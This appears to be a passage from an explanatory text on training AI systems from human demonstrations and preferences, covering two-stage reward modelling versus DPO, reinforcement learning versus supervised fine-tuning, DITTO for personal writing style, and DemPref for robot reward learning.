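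The researchers then compared the two in practice, again on summaries of Reddit posts. To make the comparison fair, they used the same human data, starting model and training algorithm (DPO) for both. In the direct version, DPO used the human comparisons. In the two-stage version, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. With another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge, the two-stage version won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, whether they used all of the human data or only a fraction.

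Several popular explanations did poorly in further tests:

- If extra generated answers made the search for a good policy easier, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped. It made almost no difference.
- If reward models were better at using varied data, the advantage should have disappeared when all the training answers came from one model. It didn't.
- If two-stage training won only because it stayed closer to the starting model, it shouldn't have won here, where both versions used the same penalty for moving away.

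The best-known argument for letting a learner act during training, that it can then learn to recover from its mistakes, doesn't obviously apply either. A robot that has left its route can go back, but a language model can't delete a word it has written. (A model that reasons at length before answering can at least notice an error and correct it in the next sentence, so the argument may have more force there.)

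### A simple judge for a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one, and that networks tend to learn simple rules from less data. In their account, the reward model learns a simple standard that fits the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write well by that standard. A direct method has to learn the complicated rule for writing straight from the data. The two-stage method is in effect limited to policies that are best under some simple standard.

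To judge a route through the maze, a program has to learn where the water is and that shorter routes are better, which a few comparisons could teach it. A program that learns the moves directly needs comparisons that settle the right direction in each of the 30 cells. But given a map and the standard for judging routes, a planner can work out all 30 moves without further help from the trainer. Swamy and colleagues use a similar example.

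A direct method scores an answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. To score the first word properly, it must learn to account for every way the answer could continue. In the experiments, models restricted to this token-by-token scoring predicted preferences less accurately than models that gave the whole answer one score, even on answers like those in the training data.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear under some conditions, and two tests looked for this. In one, the model wrote summaries of only two words, which took hardly any planning, and two-stage training improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, the researchers replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written one. Two-stage training brought no improvement there. A judge can score a summary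 this way only if it knows the human-written one, and a writer who knew it could copy it.

The two successful predictions are good but incomplete evidence for the theory. The theory also implies that the advantage should vanish with enough data, and the experiments never reached that point. Other effects of the two-word limit could explain why the advantage disappeared. GPT-4o or a formula did the judging in the key tests, so the simple standard was a program's rather than a person's. The experiments compared two ways of using preference data, so they are only indirect evidence about why feedback improves on demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to that question, since inverse reinforcement learning also starts by looking for a simple standard behind complicated behaviour.

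### When the rules change

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks whose rules changed after training. A program checked the answers and gave the reward, so their results concern the value of trial and error rather than human approval.

In a card game, a model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Each task came in a text version and a version with images. Both methods started from the same model, which had already had some supervised training, and then used equal amounts of computation.

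| Result under the new rules | Before further training | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card figures are shares of games solved, and the navigation figures are shares of correct steps. The prompt always stated the new rule, so the model could have followed it. Random turns would probably score higher than 1.3%, which suggests that the supervised model was still answering with compass directions.

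Changes in appearance had similar effects. Reinforcement learning on black cards only raised the success rate on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while supervised training on black cards lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the navigation score in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while supervised training on New York routes lowered it to 11.1%.

The title overstates the case, though. In the card game under new rules, reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points, and the gain depended on how many times a checker could review the model's answers. After a wrong answer, the checker returned a description of the error and the model could try again. Reinforcement learning improved results under the new rules by about 6 points with ten checks per problem, but by only half a point with one. Some of the apparent improvement in generalisation may therefore come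 from practice in using corrections.

Reinforcement learning also needed the demonstrations. When Chu and colleagues left out the supervised stage, every run of the card game failed because the model rambled and the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. Reinforcement learning couldn't fix a model that had overfitted to the old rule after too much supervised training, either. The right amount of supervised training depends on the starting model. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained a different model by reinforcement learning without any supervised stage.

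*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, looks for the answer in the training data. It accepts that reinforcement learning usually generalises better than supervised training, but proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the supervised examples. It also cites evidence that relatively small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement learning. If so, some of the weakness of supervised training comes from the demonstrations and not from imitation itself. A small model with an excellent teacher can improve a lot before it reaches the teacher's level.

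### Four emails against 500 comparisons

Meta preferred comparisons because models had begun to write as well as the annotators. That reason doesn't apply when the goal is to write like one particular person, because nobody does that better than the person. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* and found that a few demonstrations were more useful than hundreds of comparisons.

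Their method, DITTO, turns demonstrations into comparisons. It briefly fine-tunes a model on a handful of a person's texts, has the model write its own versions, and assumes that the person would prefer the originals. It then trains the model on these pairs with DPO, has the new model write new versions, and repeats the process. In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's text, and 20% compare one with an earlier model's text. The other 10% compare a later model's text with an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model is improving. Ibarz and colleagues had also turned demonstrations into comparisons, by having their program rank expert clips above an agent's early play.

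Sixteen people, many of them PhD students familiar with language models, tried DITTO on emails. Each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, often by editing a draft from GPT-4. They then compared emails from five systems on two new tasks, without knowing which system had written each one.

| System | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the four emails | 55.5% |
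| GPT-4, with the four emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, with a prompt the participant wrote and refined | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, with only the task | 27.3% |

People did better by showing what they wanted than by describing it. GPT-4's emails were full of stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well", and even examples in the prompt didn't fully remove that style. In a larger test on the writing of 20 authors, judged by GPT-4, DITTO also beat supervised fine-tuning by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

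To compare DITTO with ordinary feedback, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of texts. The judgements brought no improvement relative to DITTO when the original model wrote the pairs. They helped when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, but matching DITTO would have taken more than 500 judgements.

One person's results are weak evidence for an exact ratio, but the explanation for the failure is convincing. Choosing between two emails conveys little about how you write if neither sounds anything like you. The comparisons partly succeeded after fine-tuning, once the demonstrations had produced something close to the person's style, which fits the usual order of demonstrations followed by feedback.

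DITTO beat plain imitation of the same emails, but it needed fresh attempts from the learner to do so. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the model's texts at the start instead of throughout training, the win rate in their tests on authors fell from 70.1% to 57.3%. DITTO also relied on a starting model that already followed instructions. Supervised fine-tuning of a raw model on the same demonstrations won only 10.4% of its comparisons with DITTO, and the researchers suspect that a model can't learn both a person's style and how to follow instructions from a handful of examples. DITTO took 15 minutes where supervised fine-tuning took two, and the trained models sometimes claimed not to know how to write code.

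An earlier method called SPIN also treats demonstrations as better than the model's own answers, yet it did worse than supervised fine-tuning in these tests. A result by Swamy and colleagues helps to explain why the idea doesn't automatically help. Suppose training raises the log-probability of each demonstration and lowers that of each answer sampled from the current model. On average, the lowering has no effect:

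Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible answers y. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so training cannot lower them all at once, and what remains is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The proof covers only this simple version. It does not apply to DITTO, because the Bradley–Terry formula gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong and because DITTO reuses texts from earlier models.

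### Choosing the next question for a robot

A company can buy a million comparisons for a chatbot that many people will use, but a person teaching a robot at home might answer only a few dozen questions, so the robot has to learn as much as it can from each answer. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, designed a method called DemPref for this situation.

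DemPref assumes, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R = w · Φ. It starts with a few demonstrations and uses them to estimate how likely each set of weights w is:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · Σ Φ(ξ))

The sum runs over the demonstrations ξ, and β represents how reliable they are. A low β leaves many weights plausible. The robot then shows the person several possible movements, asks which is best, updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule, and repeats.

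Demonstrations may mislead even when they are skilful. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. They would therefore dislike a car that copied their driving. Asking them to compare ways of driving is a more direct way to learn what they want.

A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily. Suppose a car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge into traffic, and slower and faster merging are equally likely to be preferred. The car could ask the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. This splits the possibilities in half, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart. If the answer matches the owner's preference 51% of the time, it provides about 0.0003 bits of information. If the choice is between 22 and 28 instead, and the answer matches 95% of the time,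 it provides about 0.7 bits. Bıyık and colleagues found that the leading method of the time didn't produce easy questions, because it ignored this difference in how easily people can answer. Their version chooses the question with the highest expected information, and stops when no question is worth the effort of answering.

They also prove that the robot should collect demonstrations before it asks questions. Intuitively, the robot can ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear, but a person who demonstrates isn't responding to the robot's uncertainty. A question asked too early may concern something the demonstrations would have settled anyway. Jeon and colleagues found the same order in their simulations. The proof assumes the robot receives demonstrations passively, so it doesn't obviously extend to robots that request particular demonstrations, such as the one Merker and colleagues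 built.

An earlier paper on DemPref, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019), found in simulations that the method needed significantly fewer questions than a standard method without demonstrations. Bıyık and colleagues followed this with two user studies on a Fetch robot, which has an arm with seven joints. Such a robot is awkward to steer, so it is a reasonable test of whether comparisons can make up for rough demonstrations. DemPref learned people's rewards more efficiently than the alternatives, and people preferred using it. The learner's task was still fairly easy, because the designers had supplied the features and the robot only had to find the weights.

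### One formula for many signals

A person may teach a robot arm by guiding it through a task, nudging it partway through a movement, or picking the better of two attempts. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) handles all three by assuming that whatever the person does is a deliberate improvement. The program makes slightly altered copies of the movement the person showed, corrected or chose. It then fits a reward model that scores the person's version above the copies, and looks for the movement with the highest score.

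This resembles D-REX, which assumed that noisier play was worse, and it has a similar weakness. If a trainer's hand slips and the robot's arm swings wide, some of the altered copies will be better than the demonstration, but the program will still learn to rate the demonstration higher.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) extends the range to six kinds of feedback, using Jeon and colleagues' formula, in which every signal is a choice from a set of options. In the maze, they might look like this:

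| Feedback | Example | What the trainer chooses from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "7 out of 10" for a 23-move run | The points on the scale |
| Comparison | The 21-move run over the 23-move run | The two runs |
| Correction | The same run without one detour | All possible changes to the run |
| Demonstration | Steering the robot to the water | All possible runs |
| Description | "Stepping onto a wet cell is worth −5" | Situations, actions and values |
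| Preference between descriptions | "A wet cell is worse than an extra move" | The descriptions |

Putting the signals into one formula makes them easy to combine but doesn't make them equally reliable. The designer still has to decide how much to trust a rating compared with a correction, and an error in that decision affects everything the learner infers.

When several kinds of feedback are available, the trainer's choice among them can be informative. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a grid with an area of lava. The person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. Someone who switches it off presumably thinks no available correction would be good enough. In simulations, a learner that took the choice of feedback into account ruled out more of the possible rewards than one that considered only the signal itself.

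The advantage grew as the simulated person chose more carefully between the two, and disappeared when the choice was random. Real people may choose for reasons unrelated to the task. In Koppol and colleagues' study, people's favourite way of teaching depended on the task. A robot that inferred preferences about its behaviour from such a choice could be wrong if the person had simply chosen what was convenient.
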